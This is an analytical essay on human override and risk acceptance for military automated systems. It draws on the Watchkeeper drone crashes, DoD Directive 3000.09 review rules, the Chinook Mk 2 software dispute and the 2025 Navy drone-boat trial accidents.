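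An experiment in which the software is often wrong could also make operators look more alert than they would be on duty. Participants who see an error in every fifth trial will soon learn to check, while a Patriot crew might go months without seeing an error.

### An override that removed the protections

The overrides described so far would have stopped an attack. The *master override* on the British Army's Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone, instead switched off the automatic protections that could abort a landing.

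On October 16, 2014, civilian operators flying a Watchkeeper drone on a training flight from West Wales Airport ended the mission early because thunderstorms were forecast. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, which quotes the service inquiry, says the crew worried that the drone's laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway. Conflicting height readings would make the drone abandon its approach, so the crew selected an override for that check. They then selected the master override too because, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016), they wanted to be sure of landing before the storm arrived.

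The drone's computer wrongly registered a touchdown while the aircraft was 10 to 15 feet above the ground in turbulent air. It pitched the nose down, as it would to slow the aircraft on the runway, and the drone dived into the ground. The landing system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed. They learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the airport's radio frequency and then tried to cut the engine, but this had no effect.

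The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how the override worked. It covers the crash of a second Watchkeeper, which came down in much the same way at Boscombe Down on November 2, 2015. The inquiry lists 20 conditions that could make the computer abort a landing. Operators could override 12 of them individually. The master override covered all 20, including the eight for which the designers had provided no individual override. Crews using it could still abort a landing by hand.

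The master override could also change how the computer detected a landing. The main wheels had no switch to signal contact with the ground. Thales, the manufacturer, had dropped such switches from the design because similar ones had failed on an earlier drone and rough landing strips could damage them. The software instead checked for a characteristic combination of vertical acceleration and nose movement, normally only within one meter of the runway. If the master override was on and the altimeters failed or disagreed late in the approach, the software began checking at 20 meters. Turbulence then had much more time to produce the same combination. The 2014 drone pitched down at 3 to 5 meters and the 2015 drone at 7, above the normal one-meter limit but within the 20-meter one.

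In 2015 the crew selected the master override after two aborted approaches, about five minutes before the crash. The design had removed fast automatic protection and left a person to do the same job more slowly. The crew could still abort manually throughout, but they had almost no time to do so once the drone began to dive. At 55 knots, roughly its approach speed, a drone in a 35-degree dive loses 7 meters of height in about half a second. Fog had cut visibility to 200 meters, and the crew were working from a container and could not directly move the drone's control surfaces.

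Neither crew was reckless. Thales recommended the master override where another landing attempt could increase the risk to life, and a storm or fog may make another circuit dangerous. The fault was in what the override did. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, agreed that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended" but thought the statement too casual. IBTimes' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* reports that he called the computer's logic "not fit for purpose".

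The military aviation regulator issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed flying in March, before the second crash. The *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) covers the 2014 crash. The government published it on August 12, 2016, nine months after the second crash.

### What screens and training can improve

The Watchkeeper interface had two faults that would slow even an alert operator. If a crew had overridden a particular check and the drone then failed it, the screen displayed a message that the landing had been aborted even though the drone was still landing. The designers had also swapped two overrides, so the one for altitude deviation suppressed the ground proximity check and vice versa. The crew's reference cards accounted for the swap, but an operator who relied on the names would have switched off the wrong check.

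Correcting such faults mainly shortens the understanding stage. In the ship example, a display that showed the target's transponder reply beside the alarm might cut understanding from eight seconds to five, which would lower the sailor's average total time to 17 seconds. If the software waits until the last useful moment, her chance of stopping the attack would rise from about 73% to 88%. If the software fires at five seconds and nobody can recall the interceptor, the deadline may pass before she understands the problem, and her chance would rise only from 0.3% to a little over 1%.

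Training affects several stages of an override. Hawley wants crews to practice on "tough cases" that make them work out when to trust the system, and he criticizes the Army's earlier reliance on drills that tested whether crews followed the steps. A crew trained that way may act fast without questioning the alarm. He also argues that automation doesn't reduce the need for training. Operators who rarely take over lose practice, and they need a deeper knowledge of the software to judge when it has gone wrong. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce.

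Hawley does not say by how much the post-2003 training improved the crews' performance. If, for example, crews caught 70% of false targets in time under the old training and 85% under the new, a researcher would need about 120 separate attempts under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Ten demonstrations with a program's best crew would therefore not show whether its new training works.

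Testing may also reveal problems too late to fix them. Hawley says substantive testing tends to come when development is almost complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a related argument about how the armed forces buy and develop software, with the 2003 Patriot losses as one of its four cases. Another is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment.

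### Control before activation and during the attack

Skeptics argue that at high speed a human override exists on paper but changes nothing. Hawley supplies some of the best evidence. American missile defenses have long had to operate under "positive human control", which he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users claimed to meet this requirement when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The calculation above also supports the skeptics in the case of a weapon that fires five seconds after detection.

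One reply is that people can exercise control earlier, when they decide where the weapon may fire, for how long, and at what. They may have hours instead of seconds to decide, and can consult a map, a flight schedule and a lawyer. The limits they set apply however slowly the operator reacts. Hawley himself accepts that a highly automated mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators could be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving each shot.

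The Patriot campaign suggests roughly how much a time limit could reduce exposure. The campaign lasted about 30 days, or 720 hours. If crews had used automatic mode only for half an hour around each of the nine missile engagements, it would have been on for 4.5 hours, or about 0.6% of the time. If the 41,000 flights were spread evenly, only about 260 would have begun during those periods. Making operators react a few seconds faster would likely reduce exposure far less.

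But the calculation assumes that crews knew when missiles were coming. The F-18 was lost after the director responded to a false track by bringing the launchers to ready, so a time limit that allows firing only after a warning depends on the warning being accurate. Limits on area also have weaknesses. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. These would help pilots who could reach and stay in them, but might also give an enemy a protected route.

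Limits on target type depend even more on the software. The batteries that destroyed the F-18 were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which should have excluded a fighter. The software applied that limit to a false track, and the interceptor's seeker then found the fighter instead. A target limit therefore needs a check whenever the weapon can choose or change its target, including after launch.

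Exercising control earlier, during planning, gives people more time to think, but it also requires them to predict the conditions of the attack. The Watchkeeper crew of 2015 made their decision five minutes ahead, with time to discuss it, and still committed the drone to a landing whose danger they did not foresee.

Supervision during an attack is worthwhile even when it is too slow to prevent the first mistake. If a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every ten minutes, a sailor who needs a minute to understand the problem can save every target after the first. Commanders used a stop control this way when they put Patriot's launchers on standby after the Tornado loss. This works only if someone finds out about the first mistake. In 2014, the Watchkeeper crew found out only when someone called them on the radio.

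A commander could limit the patrol boat's automatic fire in a crowded strait to one stretch of water for 30 minutes, and to vessels approaching at more than 25 knots, which would exclude most fishing boats. The sailor would then have fewer possible targets to supervise and several minutes for each. When defending against a missile in open water, the commander might have to accept that nobody will stop an individual shot, and rely on the limits alone. The program should test and describe these two uses separately, because a sailor's success in the strait does not show that she could stop the missile defense in time.

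## Who accepts the remaining risk, and who can refuse approval

Suppose testing of the patrol boat leaves one hazard unfixed. Under jamming, the stop command fails 40% of the time, and a runaway boat could kill someone. The earlier risk calculation rated this hazard High. The program can redesign the radio or keep the boat away from jammers. Otherwise it needs an official willing to sign for the risk as it stands, which is called *risk acceptance*.

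### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), an instruction that applies to all the services, ties the signature to the risk level.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | That official's main job | Must the user concur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Program manager | Delivering one system on cost and schedule | No |
| Serious | Program executive officer level | Running a group of related programs | Yes |
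| High | Component acquisition executive | Running a whole service's purchasing | Yes |

The boat's lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, writes up the jamming hazard. Someone has to accept the risk before the program exposes people to it, whether in a deployment or in a trial with a support boat nearby. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, who in the Navy is an assistant secretary, because neither the program manager nor the program executive officer above her can accept it. If several services share the boat, officials in the lead service accept the risk for all of them.

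A program manager can accept a hazard's risk herself if it is rated Medium. A hazard that can kill is difficult to rate that low, so a dispute is more likely to be over whether it is Serious or High. On a clear link, the program executive officer decides if the failure rate is 3%, and the acquisition executive decides if it is 6%. Two failures in forty test runs would be consistent with either rate, so who signs may depend on whose estimate the program uses.

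The acquisition executive can check the program manager's account against an independent review. Under the same instruction, each service must use independent review teams, and the executive approves their members to keep out anyone the program office might influence. The team reports directly to the executive, who must be satisfied that the program manager has corrected the problems it finds. The team cannot itself stop the program, but a tester who has seen the boat ignore a halt command can reach the executive through it without going through her own manager.

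### The user's concurrence

Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a *user representative* must formally concur. Military Standard 882E defines this representative as a command or agency. For fielding, it is the organization designated to represent the system's users, and for a test, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. The representative must be at the same level as the official accepting the risk, so a Navy lieutenant cannot concur in a decision by an assistant secretary.

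The fleet's representative can formally veto acceptance of the jamming risk. If the representative refuses to concur, the acquisition executive cannot properly accept the risk, and the program has to improve the boat, restrict its use or persuade the representative's superiors. But the representative also wants the boats, and a fleet that is losing sailors on crewed patrols may reasonably concur in a risk that alarms the engineers.

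The concurrence also comes from a headquarters. Neither the captain of the support boat nor the crew of a fishing vessel in the boat's path has a vote of their own. If the risk is rated Medium, even the headquarters has no part in the decision, which is another reason for a reviewer to check how the program calculated the rating.

### Whether the reorganization moved these powers

Hegseth's purchasing reforms of November 2025 replace program executive officers with *portfolio acquisition executives*, who have more freedom to trade off cost, schedule and performance. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army ordered the creation of one for autonomy in October 2026, with centralized acquisition authority. It is unclear whether the reforms have changed who accepts safety risk. The 2020 instruction refers to the "program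 executive officer-level", which seems broad enough to cover the new executives, so they can probably accept Serious risks. It is unclear whether any of them can also accept High risks.

The new portfolio manager for unmanned systems seems less likely to take over signing authority. The National Law Review predicts that the office will stay small and that the military services will keep doing most of the purchasing.

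The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could bring larger changes because Hegseth wants it to have budget and purchasing powers like those of Special Operations Command, which has its own acquisition executive and uses much of what it buys. A November 30 memo that Vincent obtained sets a December 31 deadline for discussing those powers with Congress. If Congress passes no law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

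If the new command bought and used its own boats, the official accepting a High risk and the user representative could both answer to the same four-star commander. The Senate committee's version of the command would have narrower purchasing powers but its own authority for operational testing, so the tester could answer to that commander too. This arrangement would speed up decisions, and the commander would have a strong interest in boats that do not kill the command's own sailors. But a concurrence is a weaker check when the person giving it works for a commander who has already promised the boats.

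### Who else can stop the program

Several bodies outside this chain examine the boat or similar systems. Depending on the body, an objection may be an order, a condition or only advice.

| Body | What it examines | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Service weapon safety board | Explosives, fuzes, and the software that arms and fires a weapon | Must normally concur, though a senior official can accept the risk over its objection |
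| Airworthiness authority | Aircraft, including most larger drones | Can block flight |
| Army test command, through a safety release | Equipment that soldiers will handle in a test | Can block soldiers from taking part |
| Legal reviewers | Whether a weapon is lawful | Can block its purchase, on legal grounds only |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether a weapon works in realistic conditions | Can block a test plan, but only advises on the purchase |

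The Navy created its weapon safety board after a rocket fired accidentally aboard the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 people. The Air Force has a board for non-nuclear munitions, and the Army has separate boards for fuzes and ignition systems. Their members come from outside the program, so an engineer who distrusts a weapon's stop control is most likely to find support there. But these boards review weapons, so they might not review the patrol boat until it carries a missile. By then, changing its radio and engine controls would be expensive.

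Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 bars a service from reviewing the same system for the same use again unless a material change has created new risk, according to ExecutiveGov. This saves work when two boards would read the same file, but it can be hard to decide what counts as the same use. A counter-drone gun with a radio cutoff might pass its review for a desert base and then move to a ship, where powerful radars could interfere with the cutoff. If an official classes both uses as base defense, the second board loses its chance to object.

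Airworthiness authorities have perhaps the clearest power to refuse approval, because an aircraft without their clearance normally stays on the ground. The patrol boat needs no such clearance, so a runaway engine would be subject to airworthiness review on a large drone but not on the boat.

The Army's test command issues safety releases, each of which sets the conditions under which soldiers may handle a system in a particular test, such as how far they must stand from it. A release can keep soldiers away from a machine that does not stop reliably, but it does not settle whether the Army should buy the machine.

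Lawyers review every weapon the services intend to buy or modify. Directive 3000.09 allows the services to support only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are consistent with the law, so a finding that a weapon is unlawful should end the program. Few disputes over stop controls will produce such a finding. An override that takes eight seconds instead of two is not unlawful in itself, though the delay could matter if the weapon's lawful use depended on someone being able to stop it.

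In November, a corrected counter-drone memo changed the routing of some legal reviews. Components now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The corrected memo also drops a line that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a "fielding review". Vincent asked the Pentagon what had prompted the changes and got no immediate answer. The legal reviews continue, but it is unclear who, if anyone, will coordinate the fielding review.

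#### The operational tester

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that it and the defense secretary would get assessments of weapons from someone other than the people buying them. The law has long barred major programs from starting operational testing until the director approves the test plan, and from starting full-rate production until the director reports on the results. The report does not have to be favorable, so the secretary can still buy a weapon that failed its tests, though Congress will have the same report.

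Directive 3000.09 extends the director's authority to approve test plans to any autonomous weapon program placed under the director's oversight. That can include cheap boats, which may never cost enough to count as a major program. The director could refuse a plan that tested a boat's halt command only in calm water with no jamming. If nobody has placed the boat under oversight, the Navy approves its own plan.

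If a software change gives a weapon a new *operating state* after the first round of operational tests, the Department of Defense directive calls for more testing as the director requires. Some changes may require testing the whole system again. An update that added a "pursue" mode to the armed patrol boat would presumably create a new operating state. Using this power takes staff, which the director's office could lose under the proposed budget cut.

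### The senior review

Directive 3000.09 adds another approval for certain autonomous weapons. It comes in two stages, and all three officials at each stage must approve.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they mainly check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review |
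| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Test results, training, the operator's controls and a completed legal review |

One refusal blocks the weapon unless someone obtains a waiver. For systems that fail, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

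At the first stage, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps engagements within the intended time and area. They also check how the weapon chooses targets and how that could affect nearby people and objects. Formal development begins fairly late. For smaller programs, it starts after the preliminary design review, by which time engineers have usually settled the basic layout. If the boat's cutoff signal shares an antenna with its video feed, the senior officials will probably first see the design after engineers have made that choice.

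At the second stage, they need evidence instead of plans. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and somebody must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures. Reprogramming is a slow way to stop a weapon, so it can't prevent the first mistaken attack on a fishing boat, but it may prevent later ones.

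A working group supports the three officials, but only as an adviser. Its members include representatives of the operational tester, the general counsel and the chief AI officer, but not the program's own safety engineers.

#### Which weapons are exempt

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at *materiel* (equipment, not people);
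- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which might include some jammers.

The third exemption is broader than the second because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. An armed patrol boat that fires automatically on approaching drone boats while a sailor supervises could therefore skip the review. If the Navy wants the same boat to search a stretch of water and attack any hostile vessels it finds, the boat needs all the approvals, even if crews will mostly use it in a semi-autonomous mode. It is less clear whether a crewed attack craft counts as materiel, since sinking it will probably kill the crew.

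All four exemptions depend on how the department intends to use the weapon. Even if a weapon's software can choose targets by itself, a program can avoid the review by declaring that an operator will always choose them, and a later commander under pressure may be tempted to break that rule. The directive has two safeguards against this. The department's purchasing rules should require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. The second safeguard depends on the tempted commander seeking that approval.

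Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has asked for clarity on who decides whether a weapon needs the review. The working group can advise on this only when a service or agency asks.

The directive tries to cover weapons that change over time. A non-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous needs the review unless an exemption applies. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. Human Rights Watch suggests that these rules might answer an old criticism that armed drones did not get proper review because they began as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The patrol boat is also going from unarmed to armed.

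#### What counts as fielding

*Fielding* means making a weapon available for operational use, and the directive separates this from "testing, exercises, or experiments". A live-fire exercise like the one off Hawaii in July therefore does not count as fielding, even if the weapon is autonomous. This is sensible, because the second stage depends on test results that nobody could collect if testing required approval. Tests are exempt from the senior review but still require risk acceptance, so someone must sign for the danger to nearby crews.

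The rule also covers prototypes once they enter operational use, but it is harder to tell when that happens if units try out new equipment during a war. If a unit takes six experimental boats on a patrol where it may meet the enemy, that looks like operational use, whatever the order calls it. The unit may still see the patrol as an experiment and never ask for approval.

#### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. One reviewer's refusal may therefore not be final. If the under secretary for policy won't approve the armed boat because its halt command is unreliable, the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

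The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 version omits that exception, but a separate section, which the waiver clause does not mention, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. On the most natural reading, lawyers must still review a weapon that receives a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to verify that they have done so.

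A safety engineer would have no comparable protection. After a waiver, the weapon must still be tested and its risks formally accepted, but no official outside the service has to review the operator's controls before fielding. Congress must now be told of each waiver, which may discourage casual use. If Congress puts the review into law, as the Senate committee proposes, the deputy secretary's power to waive it will depend on the final act.

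#### What is known about its use

Very little is public about how the senior review has been used. In 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed it. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual systems.

The 2019 statement could mean that the department had built no weapons of the kind the review covers, which would be reassuring, or that programs had designed and described theirs to fit the exemptions. If the second explanation is right, outsiders can't tell whether the review influences what programs build or only what they write down.

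Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Just Security says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually cross the threshold. The annual reports to Congress on approvals should show whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon, but only if Congress or the department publishes them.

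### Britain after the Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people aboard died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. His Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the aircraft's *safety case*, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, had missed serious design faults. The people preparing it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. He also found that years of budget cuts and reorganization had distracted the Ministry of Defence from airworthiness.

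Britain then separated regulation from responsibility for the risk to life. A new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which became part of the Defence Safety Authority in 2015, set the rules and checked compliance. Named *duty holders* in the operating chain of command became responsible for the risk. For aircraft, these are typically the commander of a base or force, an officer above that commander, and the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for keeping the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must refer the risk up the chain if they can't.

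For the jamming hazard, the British system differs from the American one mainly in who signs for the risk. In the United States, the purchasing chain accepts the risk and the user concurs. In Britain, the commander whose people operate the system holds the risk, while the purchasing organization supplies the equipment and the evidence. A British duty holder who distrusts the halt command can keep the boats in harbor, but she may need the budget holder to pay for a replacement radio before the boats are useful again.

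The regulator controls neither the program's budget nor its schedule, but it is part of the ministry, which wants the equipment in service. It is therefore less independent than an outside agency would be. The arrangement also has limits in practice, since the regulator's safety advice after the first Watchkeeper crash did not prevent the second.

### Should the budget holder accept the risk?

The best argument for letting the budget holder sign is that safety decisions have costs elsewhere, and somebody has to compare them. Suppose a better radio for 100 patrol boats takes six months to develop, and the boats have a ten-year life. In the jammed case, the probability of a mishap over a boat's life falls from 0.008 to 0.0006 with the new radio. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) Across the fleet, the repair would prevent about 0.74 mishaps:

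100 × (0.008 − 0.0006) = 0.74

Six months is a twentieth of the boats' life, so if the Navy sends them out now and repairs them later, it adds only about 0.037 expected mishaps. If the crewed patrols that the boats would replace result in an average of 0.2 deaths in six months, and each mishap kills one person, waiting for the radio is more dangerous. A regulator who considered only the boats might still insist on waiting. An official with authority over the whole program could send the boats and pay for the repair, and would be clearly responsible if the repair were never made.

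But the budget holder sees only part of this trade-off. She knows the price of the radio and the cost of delay, while people in the fleet know how dangerous crewed patrols are. So the argument for a single accountable person supports the British duty holder at least as well as the American acquisition executive, though neither controls everything the decision involves.

The conflict of interest comes partly from timing. Suppose the official who accepts the jamming risk stays in her post for three years. The cost of the new radio and the six-month delay both fall within that time. If the boats are never repaired, the fleet can expect about 0.8 mishaps over ten years, or 0.24 during her three, so she has nearly a four-in-five chance of leaving before the first one. This can affect her judgment even if she isn't cynical, because a late delivery is certain and visible, while the accident will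 probably happen after she leaves.

The same official is also responsible for the people who produce the estimate, and an engineer whose manager needs a 3% failure rate knows which assumptions the manager would prefer. Moving the sign-off to a separate regulator would replace this conflict of interest with a bias toward refusing approval, because the regulator is blamed for accidents but seldom for the patrols that its refusal prevented.

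It seems better to let the budget holder or commander accept a risk for a limited time, based on an estimate that someone outside the program has checked. The American instruction already provides part of this through independent teams and user concurrence, but it sets no expiry date for an acceptance. With a six-month limit on the jamming risk, the program manager would have to return with the new radio or explain why it is missing. Without that limit, the Navy could operate the boats for ten years under an acceptance that made sense for the first six months.

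## How officials overrule technical objections

Officials can overrule a technical objection in several ways, few of which require anyone to answer it. For example, an official who accepts a risk for ten years on reasoning that covered only six months has overruled the engineer without telling her she was wrong. In the examples below, a tester has seen the patrol boat ignore its halt command under jamming.

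| Route | Example on the patrol boat | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone signs for the risk | The acquisition executive accepts the jamming hazard, and the fleet concurs | A signature and a stated risk level |
| Officials reclassify the system | The Navy calls a patrol an experiment, or declares that a sailor will select every target | A label, perhaps with a reason |
| Officials relax the requirement | The permitted failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the boat passes | A new number |
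| Officials approve now and promise a fix | The boats deploy, and the better radio is due next year | A condition that someone has to enforce |
| Officials narrow the objector's remit | The safety board may examine the missile but not the radio | Often nothing that mentions the objection |
| The warning never arrives | The executive's summary gives only the results from calm water | None |

All but the last of these methods can be legitimate, since some work labeled experimental is in fact experimental and some requirements are too strict. Whether the decision-maker knows about the objection matters more. Requiring a formal signature makes this likely, because the signed document has to include the hazard.

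### The Chinook Mk 2

Britain has published an unusual amount about one such dispute. In the early 1990s Boeing was upgrading the Royal Air Force's Chinook transport helicopters to the Mk 2 standard. The Chinook has a crew and is not autonomous, but the upgrade put software in control of the fuel supply to both engines. The system is called *full authority digital electronic control* (FADEC), and the dispute was over whether anyone could show that its software was safe.

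*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes how the aircraft was approved. The Ministry of Defence's flight-test center at Boscombe Down tested it and gave advice, and a project team built the safety case. The Controller Aircraft, a senior official in the ministry's purchasing arm, issued a release that set the limits for flying, and the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff then authorized squadrons to use the aircraft. The Controller could issue the release even if the testers withheld their support.

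In 1993 they withheld their support because they could not verify the FADEC software or adequately quantify its unpredictable performance. They called the result an "unquantifiable risk". A contractor, EDS-Scicon, had examined less than 20% of the code, found 485 anomalies and abandoned the assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. If the rest of the code was similar, the total would have been more than 2,400. An anomaly can be as minor as a confusing comment, so the count doesn't show that the software was dangerous, but someone has to examine each anomaly to find out. EDS-Scicon also identified one potential flaw in the processor that might eventually make the system operate incorrectly.

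The engine's manufacturer, Textron Lycoming, said in a white paper that these concerns were misplaced. Computer Weekly, which campaigned on the case, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the ministry had trusted this assurance while pursuing a secret arbitration against the same company. A written answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, says the ministry's case against the company arose from faulty test procedures early in development and was irrelevant to a later crash. The dispute could still have been a reason to treat the company's assurances with caution.

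On November 9, 1993, Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, authorized squadron use soon afterward. Philip and colleagues say that Spiers had considered all the advice available. The Public Accounts Committee looked into the matter in 2000 and concluded that the ministry had relied on "its judgement on advice from the manufacturers".

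The RAF also badly needed helicopters. Aircraft sent away for the upgrade were returning late, which left fewer to fly. In Northern Ireland, the alternative to flying was often to travel by road, and the armed forces had begun moving most troops there by air in 1988, after a terrorist attack on an Army bus.

The officials did not simply ignore the testers. Spiers's release made their proposed restrictions compulsory:

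- The helicopter could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land if one engine failed.
- Crews had to make extra checks before flight on the system that protects the engines from overspeeding.
- If an engine switched to its backup mode or behaved oddly, the crew had to land as soon as possible.

The testers also warned that the "Engine Fail" light could come on falsely, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds. At 100 knots, a helicopter crew could fly about 600 meters before knowing whether the warning was real.

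The Mk 2 therefore entered service despite the testers' objections, but with most of the flying restrictions they wanted. The committee complained that the ministry had moved to "full release to service" without following its experts' recommendations. That complaint seems too strong about the restrictions, but it is fair about the software, which entered service without a rewrite or full independent assurance.

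### The promised fix

The testers had recommended rewriting the software, according to a question Lord Vivian put to the government (Hansard, 2002). But the defense minister John Spellar told the House of Commons that the only revisions to the interim release had been nine changes made later in 1994 (Hansard, 2001). One gave the system a memory for the position of an engine lever, to prevent an unwanted shutdown.

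In June 1994 Boscombe Down suspended its own test flights while it waited for the manufacturers to resolve technical questions, and it resumed them in October. The squadrons kept flying throughout, because the suspension did not affect their release and the testers had no authority to ground them.

This annoyed some people in the RAF. The blog Campaign4Change, whose author has campaigned on the case, quotes a draft memo from that June in which a senior officer wrote that Boscombe Down's attitude "does nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft". The officer contrasted it with the front line's efforts to bring the helicopter into service. But the Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents bereaved families, lists an internal memo in which someone else in the ministry recommended grounding the fleet because the software's standard was inadequate.

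In May 1998, four and a half years after the interim release, the House of Commons Defence Committee found that the software still lacked final approval. The committee did not think this raised safety-critical questions, but it wanted the ministry to resolve the weight limit promptly. The full release followed in September. In October a minister told the committee that a statistical analysis of the fleet's operations had allowed the ministry to raise the limit to 24.5 tonnes.

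Flying experience is evidence of safety, but it takes a great deal of flying to show that a dangerous failure is rare enough. In an invented example, 30 helicopters each fly 250 hours a year for four years without a dangerous FADEC failure. Those 30,000 hours show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the same fleet would have to fly for about 400 years without such a failure. Verifying the code was supposed to provide the assurance that flying could not.

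The ministry defended the upgrade by saying it arrived on time, cost less than planned and exceeded the RAF's original requirement. Government auditors agreed on the time and cost, and found that the dispute over the engine controller had no significant effect on acceptance into service. Collins, in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*, stressed another finding from the same audit, that the ministry's own specialists had not approved safety-critical software that went into service. Both accounts can be true, because a program can meet its schedule by leaving a technical objection unresolved.

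#### What the crash can't settle

The dispute is well known mainly because of an accident whose cause nobody has established. On June 2, 1994, a Chinook Mk 2 hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The accident inspector found that both engines had been operating normally, but he could not verify that the aircraft, which carried no flight recorders, had been free of faults before the impact. Philip and colleagues recommended that the ministry withdraw its finding that the pilots had been grossly negligent. The families' campaign filed for judicial review in September 2025, according to Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash*.

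Whether or not FADEC contributed to the crash, the testers may have been right that nobody could quantify the software's risk, and Spiers may have made a defensible choice given the shortage of helicopters.

The aircraft's later record doesn't settle the dispute either. In the Commons debate on the review, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011), one speaker said the Chinook had had an excellent safety record since the accident. That record comes from helicopters with revised software that flew for years under the testers' restrictions, so it is weak evidence about the safety of the aircraft the testers declined to support.

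### The drone-boat trials of 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, more than a dozen of them according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Idling is a natural safe state for a boat that can't process its inputs, but it left the boats in the way of other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight and finished at nine the next morning.

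Four sailors then added an unusually blunt warning to a routine follow-up report. They described continuous violations of security and safety and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes it.

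The Navy replied that it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril acknowledged that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats and said the fault was fixed before testing resumed. If so, the sailors got the correction they wanted. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company vetted the fix, who read the sailors' report, or who decided that testing could continue. The warning may have prompted the fix, or Anduril might have made it anyway.

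The next month, a drone boat under tow capsized its support boat in a California harbor. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" at the time. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains that the command was an accidental override. An operator on the dock had remotely disabled a safety lock that was supposed to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea.

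In autonomous mode, the drone boat's software required it to stay at least 80 meters from every other object, but it was tied to a support boat. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support boat, then turned and drove toward it. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. A second support boat moved between the drone and the man in the water, and a third pulled him out. The episode lasted three minutes.

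The boat was running software from L3Harris, another defense company, which said the operator did not work for it. So the accident does not confirm what the sailors had said about Lattice. It somewhat supports their wider complaint about safety in the trials, though one operator's mistake is weak evidence of continuous violations.

Officials responded to the June accident much as a safety engineer would have wanted. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy immediately halted the activity for a safety review. The boats gained a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their operating mode, and rival companies were to share safety lessons. A better procedure alone would have cost less, but Military Standard 882E ranks procedures below equipment changes like these.

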